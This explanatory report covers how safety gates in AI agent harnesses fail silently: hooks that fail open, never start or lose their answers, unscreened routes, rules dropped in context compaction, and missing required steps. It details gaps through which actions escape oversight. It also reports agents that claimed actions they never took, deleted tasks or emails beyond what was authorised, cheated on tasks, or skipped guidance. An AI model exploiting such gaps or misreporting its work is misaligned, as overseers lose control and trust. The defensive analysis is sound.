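# Silent skips in AI agent pipelines: why omitted safety checks leave no trace and how to make them visible

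## Safety gates in agent pipelines and what a silent skip is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model itself produces only text, but with tools it can run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds its prompts, carries out the actions it requests and keeps the history of the run. Developers put gates in front of some of those actions. A gate is any check that should run before an action takes effect. It can be a few lines of code, a second model, or a person who clicks "approve".

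A silent skip is an action that went ahead without a required check and whose record does not show that the check was missing. If the log notes the missing check, the skip is not silent, and someone can review the action later. A check that ran but was not recorded is not a silent skip either, though a reader of the log often cannot tell the difference.

Safety gates matter more now that agents have moved from looking up information to taking actions. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that "action" tools, which let agents directly edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% of the tools in use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

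### From the model's request to the action

A tool call is a single request by the model to take an action through the harness, written as structured text that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. Pocock's *Permission request* describes how the harness usually handles a call. It first checks the call against the current permission mode and any approvals the user has saved. If the call is pre-approved, it runs at once. Otherwise, the harness pauses and prompts the user for approval. The call runs if the user agrees. If not, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call.

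Some harnesses let users add gates of their own along this path. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does so through hooks, which are user-written programs that the harness starts at set points. In the guide to hooks that Anthropic publishes, a call travels like this:

1. The model asks for a tool, say the command line, with the command `npm test`.
2. Before running anything, the harness starts every hook that matches the tool and passes it the session's ID, the working directory, the tool's name and the arguments.
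3. Each hook reports back, in the simplest case through its exit code, the number that a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call, and the model receives the hook's message as the reason. Code 0 means "no objection". If several hooks return different decisions, the most restrictive one applies.
4. The harness applies its permission rules, which can allow the call, forbid it or put it to the user.
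5. The tool runs, and the result goes back to the model. Hooks that fire after this point can log the result but cannot undo it.

According to Anthropic's reference documentation, if a hook returns no decision in the third step, the call continues through the normal permission flow, so the lack of a decision does not count as approval.

Every request and every result passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to keep a log. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* lists easier monitoring as a benefit for that reason. There is usually more than one log, though. Claude Code has a transcript for the user and an optional debug log. It can also export telemetry, which Anthropic says includes counters, log events for each prompt, model request, error and tool result, and (in beta) traces with an entry for each tool call and each hook. A trace is the ordered record of what an agent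 and its harness did in one run. The external system that the agent acts on usually keeps its own records too. For example, a payment processor keeps a ledger of refunds regardless of what is in the agent's logs.

The most important entry here is the decision record, which shows whether a gate ran on a given action, what it decided and on whose authority. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, logs this record separately from the outcome. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) lists one event for the decision (approved, denied or aborted, and whether the configuration or the user decided) and another for the tool's result, which links back to the decision. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how an AI triage agent uses such entries when security software flags something odd on a machine. The agent reads the original request, the approval decisions and the tool results so that the security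 team can distinguish between expected behavior, mistakes and real trouble.

Anthropic's equivalent fields hold "accept" or "reject" and one of six sources: the configuration, a hook, or one of four kinds of user decision. None of the six indicates that a hook should have run but didn't.

The transcript records even less. According to the hooks guide, it includes a summary line when a hook blocks a call or hits an error, but "success is silent". A hook that ran without blocking the call therefore leaves the same transcript as a hook that never started. The debug log distinguishes the two, but only if the user turned it on beforehand.

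### Gates that give no answer, and gates that someone has waived

A gate can allow an action, block it, or fail to give an answer, for example because the program crashes, the second model times out, or the person is unavailable. The harness must still handle the call when no answer comes. Letting the action proceed is called failing open, and stopping it is called failing closed.

Real systems differ in whether a failed check blocks the action. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a gate in which a second model judges each proposed tool call. The judge receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments and a description of the tool, and returns either "allow" or "block". An invalid reply, an error or a timeout counts as a block, and a block ends the whole run. In Claude Code, if a hook exits with any code other than 0 or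 2, the action proceeds and an error notice appears in the transcript. For human approval, UT Austin lecture slides on authorization include a comment in sample code that an operator's unavailability must never be treated as implied permission.

Documentation sometimes uses "fail open" in a different sense, depending on which component fails open. Claude Code has a filter that decides whether to start a hook for a given command. Anthropic's guide describes this filter as failing open when it cannot parse the command, which means the hook runs, the cautious outcome.

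How often a gate fails to return a decision depends partly on the type of gate. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) presents guards for shell commands and code edits that run in microseconds to milliseconds, which leaves little time for a failure. A model-based hook in Claude Code has 30 seconds by default, or 60 if it can use tools, and a human reviewer may take hours.

A waiver, unlike a breakdown, is a deliberate rule or setting that lets an action pass without the full check. Mastra, a framework for building agents, gives each tool or category of tools one of three policies (*Tool approvals and permissions*). Under `ask`, the harness pauses and emits an event requesting approval; under `deny`, it blocks the tool; under `allow`, the tool runs without a prompt. Users can also grant a trusted tool an exception for the whole session. These waivers are reasonable, because an agent that needed a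 click for every file it read would be impractical, and people who must click all day stop reading what they approve. But a waiver and a breakdown both end with an unchecked action, and anyone reviewing it later has to rely on what the harness recorded to tell which one occurred.

### One refund, four histories

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent issues 2,000 refunds a day. Company policy requires an automated check on every refund to confirm that the order exists, the return window is still open, and the shop has not already paid the money back. The 200 refunds above $500 also need a person's approval. The two gates should produce 2,200 favorable decisions a day, 2,000 from the automated check and 200 from people.

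Now take a single request, for $640, and look only at the automated check. It has four possible histories.

| What happened to the policy check | Entry in the log of executed refunds | What a decision record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| It ran and passed the refund | order 88213, $640.00, completed | check ran; passed |
| It ran and blocked the refund | no entry | check ran; blocked; reason |
| A rule waived it | order 88213, $640.00, completed | check waived; which rule |
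| It never ran | order 88213, $640.00, completed | check did not run |

If only executed refunds are logged, the entry is the same whether a check passed, was waived or never ran. A blocked refund leaves no entry, just as if the customer had never asked for one. A $640 refund also needs a person's approval, which could likewise have been given, waived or never sought. The same log entry could therefore result from nine combinations, only one of which includes both checks.

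Log totals don't reliably reveal a skipped check. Suppose the policy check normally rejects 20 requests a day. If it stopped running, the daily log would grow from 2,000 lines to 2,020, an increase that a busy Monday would hide.

Something similar happened at Anthropic, with a gate on conversations rather than on tool calls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so the log of flagged conversations was empty, just as it would have been if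 there had been nothing to flag.

Anthropic could reconstruct the missing checks only because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran a model over every human turn from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The harm was probably small, but the company also concluded that other unknown gaps of this sort were now more likely.

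### Why a missing check is harder to notice than an error

When a program crashes, it leaves a message, a code and a time, which monitoring software can search for and use to alert someone. A step that never starts leaves no log entry to search for, so a reader will notice the omission only if they already know that an entry should be there.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a plain example from a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. Developers wrote, tested, registered and deployed a new daily job, but it never ran because the last step, adding a line to the scheduler, depended on a person remembering it. Two checks that might have caught the omission were faulty and missed it, and the job's absence "produced no log to scan".

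A second case from the same system is worse because it left a false record. The software that ran the system's internal checks looked for each check's code in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a different field. For months, the software ran an empty program for each of those 67 checks and counted it as a pass because it reported no problem.

When a check has no entry, a reader also cannot tell whether it didn't happen or just wasn't recorded. Wu describes a backup that failed for 60 days because the operating system denied it access to a disk. The developers' diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned empty output, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal.

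Some gaps in a log are deliberate. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool invocation quickly becomes too expensive. They recommend logging selectively, as in network monitoring, where operators may record one packet in 1,000. At that rate, the refund agent's log would keep the decisions on about two of its 2,000 daily refunds. For the other 1,998, a reader couldn't tell from a missing entry whether a check had been skipped. The log would need special markers to distinguish skipped checks from entries omitted by sampling.

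It is hard to say in general how long such silences last. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. The silences lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people reading the system's output as ordinary users caught roughly 70% of the failures. These figures come from one system, and its designer classified the incidents. They also necessarily exclude failures that the tests caught and failures that are still silent. They therefore don't measure how common silent failures are, but they show that such failures can persist while a large set of tests passes.

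An agent's statement that it checked the refund policy also doesn't establish that it did, because the statement is only text generated by the model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have sent a message, redacted information or completed a booking when the trace contained no such tool call. When logs are missing, even a known action can stay unexplained. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) mentions an unmonitored agent that deleted a large number of tasks while its permission prompts were off. Without execution logs, the company could not establish what the agent had been trying to do.

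### Stop, record, or detect from outside

There are three proposed remedies. The first is to stop the action whenever a required check has not run. *SkillSentry* (2026) extends this to whole procedures: its checker blocks an agent from finishing while a required step is missing and sends it back to plan again. The second is to let the action through and note the skip in the decision record, so that work continues and a reviewer knows where to look. The third is to detect the missing check from outside, by comparing what happened with what should have happened or by raising an alert when an expected signal does not arrive. A company can combine them. The refund agent could hold the 200 large refunds until somebody answers, let the small ones through with a note that the check did not run, and compare the day's gate decisions with the payment processor's ledger every night. Stopping and recording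 both rely on the harness to register that the check is missing, and in Wu's case of the 67 empty checks the software had recorded only passes. Detection from outside relies on a second record that the harness does not write, but it usually finds the gap after the money has been sent.

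## How faults in the surrounding software stop a check from running

Ordinary programming faults often keep the harness from detecting that a check is missing, or leave a trace so slight that nobody acts on it. Most of the public cases concern Claude Code, a coding agent, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Both let users write hooks and have detailed documentation and busy bug trackers, so a long list of reports doesn't mean they are worse than other harnesses.

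### A crash can block everything or nothing

In Claude Code, a hook that fails lets the call through by default, although people who write hooks to block calls usually expect the opposite. According to Anthropic's current reference, a hook has to refuse a call explicitly, with exit code 2 or a printed refusal. Unix programs conventionally return 1 when they fail, so a hook that crashes usually doesn't block the call. Cursor's documentation describes nearly the same rule: exit code 2 blocks the call, and other failures let it through by default.

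The effect of a typo therefore depends on the language of the hook. Bash exits with code 2 on a syntax error. As *7 Common Hook Mistakes* explains, Claude Code treats that code as a refusal and blocks every call that the hook covers. If the hook covers all tools, the agent can't open files to look for the mistake. Python exits with code 1 on a syntax error, so Claude Code notes an error and lets every call through.

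Suppose the online shop had written its refund check as a hook. If a careless edit broke a Bash version, no refunds would go out, and customers would complain within hours. If the same edit broke a Python version, every refund would go out, including the 20 a day that the check should reject. The Python fault is more harmful, and it would take longer to find because customers who get their money back don't complain.

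| State of the hook | Exit code | What Claude Code does by default |
|---|---|---|
| It ran and had no objection | 0 | lets the call continue |
| It ran and refused the call | 2 | blocks the call |
| Bash script with a syntax error | 2 | blocks the call |
| Python script with a syntax error | 1 | lets the call continue, shows an error notice |
| Script that the shell cannot find | usually 127 | lets the call continue, shows an error notice |
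| Still running at its time limit | none | lets the call continue |

The permission rules still apply to a call that continues, but in an unattended session with relaxed rules, the hook may have been the last check on it.

The error notice, which includes the first line of the hook's error output, does distinguish a crash from a pass, but people miss such notices. In *Your Claude Code hooks probably fail open*, redpa describes a hook that was meant to block destructive shell commands but crashed on startup after a small edit. Claude Code ran the command anyway. According to redpa, there was no warning, and they found the fault only because they were reading the logs for an unrelated reason.

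*Make hooks fail loudly* gives the same exit-code rules for Claude Code 2.1.153, and they remain the default. But since version 2.1.295, operators can add `onFailure: "block"` to a hook that runs a command or calls a web service. This setting blocks the tool call if the hook crashes, fails to launch, times out or returns an unreadable answer.

On Windows machines without Git Bash, the copy of Bash that comes with Git for Windows, some failing hooks block the call even without that setting. Anthropic warns that a hook written for PowerShell, the Windows shell, loses this behavior once someone installs Git for Windows. An operator could therefore test a hook, see that it blocks the call when it fails, and later lose that protection by installing Git.

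### Hooks that never start

A hook can also fail before its first line runs. Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes a case from Claude Code's issue tracker, number 81458, in which the project's path contained a space and the configuration gave the path without quotation marks. A shell splits an unquoted path at the space and tries to run the first part as a program. It finds no such program and returns exit code 127. In one session, eleven hooks failed this way a total of 6,865 times, while the tool calls went ahead.

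An operator can easily miss that such hooks are failing. Claude Code's hooks menu still lists them, because it shows what is configured and not what has run, and the scripts behave correctly when someone runs them by hand. In this case the session recorded exit code 127 every time, so the skips were not strictly silent. They still went unheeded thousands of times, which suggests that recording skips is not enough on its own.

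The figure needs some caution. "Todd Mercer" is a pen name used by the developer-tools team at Aident, a company that sells tool connections for agents. The article repeats the count from the issue without explaining how the reporter arrived at it, and doesn't give a version of Claude Code. The mechanism is better supported, because Anthropic warns that a mistyped path keeps the hook from ever running and that a hook that can't start doesn't block by default. Operators can avoid the split path by adding an `args` field to the hook's configuration, which makes Claude Code start the program directly instead of through a shell. They still need `onFailure: "block"` if they want other launch failures to stop the call.

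Some harnesses discard a faulty hook even earlier, while loading the configuration. According to GitHub's *Hooks reference*, if a file in the Copilot agent's hooks folder contains one malformed entry, Copilot drops that entry, logs the problem and loads the others. An operator who sees the other hooks working could assume that they all are. A malformed entry in `settings.json` makes Copilot reject every hook in the same section, so one typo can remove all the gates defined there.

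A fail-closed setting can't block an action if the harness never tries to start the hook. In *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, a Cursor user describes hooks that stopped firing after an edit to the configuration file and didn't recover after four restarts. The user had set one gate to fail closed, but a write that it should have blocked went through. To check whether the script was starting, the user added a line at the top that wrote to a file. The file appeared when the user ran the script by hand, but never when Cursor should have run it.

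### Empty results that look clean

A hook that finishes and returns 0 can hide a failure more thoroughly than a crash would. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (Rajiv, 2026) describes one such hook, which scanned each commit (a saved set of changes to code) for passwords, keys and confidential terms before letting it through.

The check used a helper program to supply the search patterns and a wrapper script to run the search and decide whether the commit could proceed. When a software package that the helper needed was missing, the helper failed and gave the wrapper no output. The wrapper treated this as an empty list of patterns, so it found nothing, returned 0 and let the commit through. The commit output included a line about the missing package, but nobody saw it at the time.

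The fault was also intermittent, because Rajiv's machine had three Python interpreters and the helper ran on whichever came first in the system's search path. His everyday interpreter had the package the scan needed, so the scan worked in normal sessions, and a test in one of them would have passed. Some sessions put the interpreters in a different order, and in those the scan did nothing. Rajiv needed an audit afterwards to find out how long the protection had been unreliable.

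This fault was in one person's code, and Rajiv has since fixed it. The new helper uses only Python's standard library, and Rajiv confirmed that it produces the same list under all three interpreters. It also adds a success marker to its output, and the wrapper blocks the commit if the marker is missing. Rajiv says that nearly every homemade wrapper he has inspected exits cleanly when something inside it breaks, though this is an impression and he gives no count.

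Hook scripts shared online can have the same weakness. Many use jq, a program that extracts fields from JSON, the text format Claude Code uses to pass the details of a call to a hook. *7 Common Hook Mistakes* warns that the hook does nothing if jq isn't installed. To handle calls that contain no command, the page also recommends hiding jq's error messages and exiting with 0 if the extracted command is empty. On a machine without jq, the extracted command is always empty, so a hook that follows this advice would block nothing and show no error. The example script in *Make hooks fail loudly* avoids this by checking for jq first and exiting with 2 if it is missing.

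In Cursor, an invisible character had the same effect. On Windows, version 3.13.10 sent hooks JSON that began with a byte order mark, a character some programs put at the start of a text. A standard JavaScript parser rejects such JSON. *On Windows, Cursor’s hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM* reports that a hook that catches the parsing error and returns an empty answer allows every command, and no error appears anywhere. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and traced it to the way PowerShell passes text between programs. They advised users to strip the character and gave no date for a fix.

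Another user hit the same bug in the command-line version of Cursor, build 2026.08.11. *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* describes a hook that should have kept the agent out of a folder. The hook refused access when the user ran it by hand without the invisible character, but in real sessions the agent read the folder freely. Because the hook was set to fail closed, the user concluded that Cursor never started it. Cursor's staff replied that the hook was running, but its error handling was turning the failed parse into permission. The fail-closed setting had no effect because the hook caught its own error and returned a valid answer, which the harness does not treat as a failure. The hook worked once the user stripped the character.

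### Answers that arrive too late or not at all

Sometimes a gate returns the right decision but the harness loses it. *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* describes this fault in Cursor 3.11.19 on Linux. Cursor receives the text a hook prints separately from the signal that the hook's process has ended. If the signal arrives first, Cursor can stop reading before it has the whole text, miss a refusal, and run the command. The problem particularly affects fast hooks and becomes more likely when the agent makes several tool calls at once. The hook log shows exit code 0 with empty or partial output. When the output is empty, the log entry can look the same as one from a hook that allowed the command.

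The user who reported the bug found it as far back as version 2.0.4 but not in 1.7.54. Cursor's staff confirmed it in July 2026 and told users not to rely on a hook's refusal alone to block risky commands until a fix was out. They had not announced a fix in that thread. Cursor's forum also lists a thread, last active on October 18, 2026, whose title again reports exit code 0 and empty output during concurrent calls, so the fault probably persisted into the autumn. According to that title, the fail-closed setting does block the call in this case.

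A garbled answer from a hook can have the same effect as a lost one. *beforeShellExecution hook* reports that Cursor 2.5.17 allowed a command when the hook returned exit code 0 but wrote its refusal in invalid JSON. Staff accepted this as a real issue. By version 3.4.17, from May 2026, Cursor blocked the action if a hook returned `null`, the JSON value for "nothing", which earlier versions had treated as permission. *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, which reported the change, said it made Cursor unusable. Staff classed the new behavior as a bug and suggested returning `{}`, an empty object, to allow the action.

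Software faults can also block a request for human approval. *Hook ASK output not stopping agent* reports that in Cursor 2.4.21, when a hook asked for a person's approval, the command ran without showing a prompt. Hooks could still refuse commands, so an operator who had tested only refusals would have missed the fault. In November 2026, a forum request for Cursor to treat "allow", "deny" and "ask" answers from hooks as authoritative was still active.

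A stalled check can also fail to stop the action. In Claude Code, when an ordinary command hook that runs before a tool call times out, the harness cancels the hook, discards its output and lets the call continue to the permission rules. Anthropic tells users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a call. But in the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a hook written as a callback blocks the call when it times out. A developer who moves a check from one form to the other therefore changes what happens when it stalls.

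Late refusals are harder to guard against. Some hooks hand the decision to a background process and then exit. If that process prints a refusal after Claude Code has stopped reading, the refusal has no effect. `onFailure: "block"` would not help if the hook had exited with 0, because exit code 0 with no output is a normal result.

### Routes that no gate covers

Even a gate that works perfectly has no effect on an action that bypasses it. AISIX, a gateway made by the company API7, passes requests between applications and AI models and can screen their content. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* states that this screening does not apply to the routes for uploading and downloading files. The gateway might therefore refuse a piece of text in a chat message but forward the same text in a file, even if the screening is set to fail closed.

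In the log, the usage record for a file transfer has fields for evidence of screening, but they are empty, and nothing marks the screening as skipped. This is documented behavior of the current product, not a bug awaiting a fix, so API7 advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

AISIX has less obvious gaps too, which depend on how an operator attaches a screening rule:

- A rule attached to a model never inspects tool calls made through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.
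- A rule attached to one model does not apply when a request is addressed to a group that contains the model, even if the group forwards the request to that same model.
- A rule with no attachment inspects nothing, and the software accepts this as a valid configuration. If someone deletes the only model to which a rule was attached, the attachment disappears with it.

The last case at least leaves a trace. The dashboard shows the rule as "Not attached", and the gateway logs a single warning.

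Claude Code has similar gaps in its matchers, the patterns that select which tools a hook applies to. Before version 2.1.314, a hook set to match `Bash` didn't run on shell commands that the agent started through the Monitor tool, although an operator could reasonably have expected it to cover every shell command. Anthropic has closed that gap, but others follow from documented rules. For instance, a hook with the matcher `mcp__memory` never runs, even though the matcher looks as though it covers every tool on a server named "memory". Claude Code compares the matcher with full tool names and finds no exact match. The operator needs `mcp__memory__.*` instead.

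Users have also reported that hooks don't fire in subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, or after compaction, when the harness replaces older context with a summary. Theory Delta's *Claude Code hooks fire unreliably* (2026) lists an issue for each, both closed without a planned fix as of April 2026. In issue 25655, a transcript showed 347 plugin hook events before compaction and none afterwards. Issue 25147 concerns background subagents that finished without triggering hooks on `Stop`, the event that fires when the main agent ends its turn.

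The subagent problem is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic's current reference states that hooks from settings files and plugins do run on tool calls inside subagents. When a subagent finishes, however, Claude Code fires a separate event, `SubagentStop`. A final test attached only to `Stop` wouldn't run then, which may explain issue 25147. For the compaction fault, "not planned" doesn't settle whether a later version changed the behavior. (Compaction can also remove instructions that the model was supposed to follow, which is a separate problem.)

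Theory Delta's list is more useful as a set of leads than as proof. It claims that in Claude Code version 2.2.19, exit code 2 failed to block any of 19 calls that started subagents. But in November 2026, seven months after the list's last update, Anthropic's reference was still citing version numbers in the 2.1 series. The list's version number looks wrong, which makes it hard to tell which release was tested or to repeat the test.

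Other products have comparable gaps. GitHub says its cloud coding agent runs on Linux and ignores hooks written for PowerShell, so a Windows team could have gates that work on its own machines and do nothing in the cloud. A user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reports in *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks* that a hook written to refuse one particular installation never did so, although other parts of the same plugin had loaded. On Cursor's forum, users report in thread titles from November 2026 that one command-line build on macOS never loads a user's personal hooks, and that cloud agents can manage pull requests without triggering any hooks. Such reports call for caution, because a user who hit the Windows bug in Cursor was also sure that the hook had never run.

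### Skipped jobs that count as successes

Coding agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a shared code base. On GitHub, a repository's owner can require certain checks before anyone merges the changes. But GitHub's *Status checks* states that a skipped job reports "Success" and does not prevent merging, even if the check is required.

GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* distinguishes skipped workflows from skipped jobs. A workflow is a file that contains one or more jobs. If GitHub skips an entire workflow, for example because the changes touch none of the folders it covers, the required checks stay "Pending" and block the merge. If a condition inside the workflow skips one job, GitHub reports that job as "Success". The condition may be a deliberate waiver, in which case this outcome is intended.

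Checks can be skipped by accident when one job depends on another. For example, a repository may require a security scan that runs only after the code has been built. If the build fails, GitHub skips the scan, which may appear to have passed and not block the merge. The changes can then be merged without a scan unless the build is also a required check. GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()` to required jobs that depend on others.

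GitHub records "skipped" and "success" as separate conclusions, so someone who opens the details can tell them apart, but its merge rule accepts both. This is current, documented behavior, so nobody should expect a fix. CircleCI, which also runs such jobs, dropped a plan to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that CircleCI would instead stop reporting them, so that required checks must run and pass before a merge.

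### One signal for "broken" and "no danger found"

All these faults occur because, at some point in the pipeline, a check that broke or never ran produces the same signal as one that found no danger, and the software treats that signal as permission to continue.

What an operator can do depends on where a skipped check becomes indistinguishable from a passed one. Claude Code receives exit code 127 when a script is missing, and GitHub has a record that it skipped a job. In both cases the software has the information but a rule disregards it, so changing the rule is enough, as with `onFailure: "block"`. In Rajiv's hook, the information was lost before the wrapper made its decision, because a failed helper and an empty pattern list both gave the wrapper nothing to read. A fail-closed setting in the harness can't repair that, because the hook still returns a normal 0. On an unscreened route,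 no gate is expected to return a result.

Rajiv's success marker removes the ambiguity by recording that the check ran. A scanner can do the same by writing "0 findings" instead of nothing. Claude Code doesn't require hooks to produce such a record, so operators who want one have to build it into the hook.

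## Checks that exist only as instructions to the model

A developer may write "run the tests before merging" or "ask before deleting" in a prompt or an instruction file and rely on the model to follow the rule. If the model skips the check, no program crashes or times out, and the harness reports no failure because nobody configured it to expect the check.

### Written rules with no control behind them

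Claude Code takes standing instructions from a project's `CLAUDE.md` file, where developers mix coding advice with security rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 of these files from public repositories to see how many of their security rules matched a built-in control, such as a permission rule or a limit on network access. A program pulled out 4,661 lines and sentences with words like "must" and "never". A language model marked 870 as security rules and compared each with a list of Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners then labeled a sample of 180 without seeing the model's answers.

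The model matched 16.6% of the rules to a control. The practitioners' labels put the estimate at 4.4% under a stricter standard, which required a control to cover the rule's action, target, condition and approver. The share of rules without a match therefore ranges from 84 to 96%. "Do not run rails credentials" meets the strict standard because a permission rule can block exactly that command. "Never commit secrets" fails because no built-in control reads the contents of a commit. A rule to publish a package only when cutting a release also fails, because a permission rule can't check whether a release is under way.

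*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the range as the share of rules without a matching control in the harness, which is somewhat broader than what Yan measured. Yan excluded hooks and did not check whether teams enforced their rules by other means, so hooks may enforce some of the unmatched rules. The search for rule words also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. Still, a developer can't tell from the file or from Claude Code which rules have a control. Approval rules may be among the least covered. The model matched 6.9% of them, compared with 31.5% of rules about destructive commands, though the human labels agreed only moderately with the model's categories.

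### Rules that a summary leaves out

A model can follow a written rule only while the rule is in its context. In compaction, the model usually writes the summary that replaces earlier context, and the agent loses any instruction the summary omits.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for "side constraints", instructions that govern how an agent does a task without changing its goal. The researchers wrote 15 such rules and planted each in the first user message of long chat, tool-use and online research histories. Most histories ran to about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. They then compacted the histories and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each rule remained. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

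That average covers very different methods. The open-weight models gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B wrote summaries, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on histories of 220,000 tokens. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting and prompt. Two simpler methods that write no summary kept almost none. One of them retains only the last five turns, so it could hardly keep a rule from the first turn. The chat histories were also artificial, each made by joining about 128 separate conversations.

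Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested newer models on long programming tasks in OpenCode, an open-source harness. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't wrap the original or derive from it. The harness asked for summaries of the session that kept the user's constraints, but the first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a dropped rule rarely returned.

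| Where the instructions came from | Sample | Kept after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that Wang and colleagues planted in long histories | 15 rules, three settings | 17% on average |
| Constraints already present in GitHub issues (Wang and colleagues) | 126 constraints | at most 28.6% with any method |
| Rules against cheating, first summary (Salle and colleagues) | 3 rules per run | about two of three |
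| Real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 269 constraints in 44 sessions | 81% |

The 17% figure is therefore not a general rate of loss, and current models in ordinary coding sessions do much better. But the 81% includes descriptions of what to build. The summaries lost only 6.2% of those, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover its goal by rereading the files it has made, whereas a rule about process often exists only in the conversation. Wang and colleagues also found that rules about process survived least often, and "run the tests before merging" is a rule of that kind.

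A lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorizing any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived. In the programming tasks, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

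### A $640 refund with a clean trace

Suppose the online shop runs its automated refund check in code but has only a written rule for large refunds. In the morning, a manager tells the agent in a message to work through the queue and get a person's approval for any refund above $500.

1. For the first few hours, the agent follows the rule. For each large refund, the trace shows a question to the manager, the manager's answer and then the refund.
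2. The context fills up and the harness has the model write a summary. The summary lists the finished refunds, the next order in the queue and the conditions for a refund, but not the approval rule.
3. The agent reaches order 88213, for $640. The automated check passes, the agent calls the refund tool, and the tool returns "completed".
4. The agent moves on to the next order.

Every entry in this trace is accurate, and none records an error. The harness has recorded a compaction, a passed check and a successful refund. It has no decision record for the approval because it has no gate that could produce one. The only clue that the approval was skipped is that the questions to the manager stop after the summary.

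Whether the check is skipped also depends on where the manager put the rule. After each compaction, OpenCode restores the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) but not the first user message. A $500 rule in the system prompt would have stayed in the context, though the agent could still have failed to follow it.

### Required steps that agents leave out

An agent can also omit a necessary step without any compaction. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "obligation" for a safety step that an agent needed to take but didn't. In one of its examples, an agent added a "remember me" login to a backup program, and the tests passed. But the agent never added the server-side check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working too long.

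To see how common such omissions are, they ran agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether code works and, separately, whether it is secure. They considered only runs whose code worked, and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the cause of each security failure. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45.6% of the runs had an unfulfilled obligation and 33.5% had a forbidden action. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 56.9% and 30.0%, and some runs had both. The size of the gap between the two categories depends on the labels, since the same insecure code can often count as either a bad action or a missing precaution.

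The same team tested whether other models could spot the omissions. Their benchmark, ObligationBench, has 240 real runs of coding agents, half of them with missing steps. Two software engineers corrected the labels. Fourteen existing models each read the task and the full run and listed what was missing. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the missing steps but also reported missing steps in about 21% of the runs that had none. Three models built as safety guards found at most 5.6%. Five models found an average of 42.8% of the missing steps when the run ended within four actions of the point where the earliest missing step became necessary, and 25.5% when it continued for more than sixteen.

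Training helped somewhat. A small model that Feng and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic runs found 57.5% of the missing steps. When they passed its findings to a coding agent that was about to finish, the share of tasks the agent completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. These detectors had to work out which precautions each task needed. Checking for a named step, such as approval before a large refund, should be easier, and a formal rule can express that requirement.

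An agent that skips its instructions can still produce the right result. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the commands, files and network connections of agents in the Codex harness, using three models on 77 tasks with three runs of each. In 17% of the tasks whose runs all passed the tests, the agents had not used the developers' guidance. In one run, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography, and the guidance told it to look up each entry in scholarly databases. None of the prescribed lookups succeeded, so the agent relied on odd-looking identifiers and a missing database match, and it passed all nine tests. The guidance was only advice, so the 17% does not measure how often agents skip safety checks. But if a similar instruction had been mandatory, the test results would not have revealed that the agent skipped it.

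### Reports of checks that never happened

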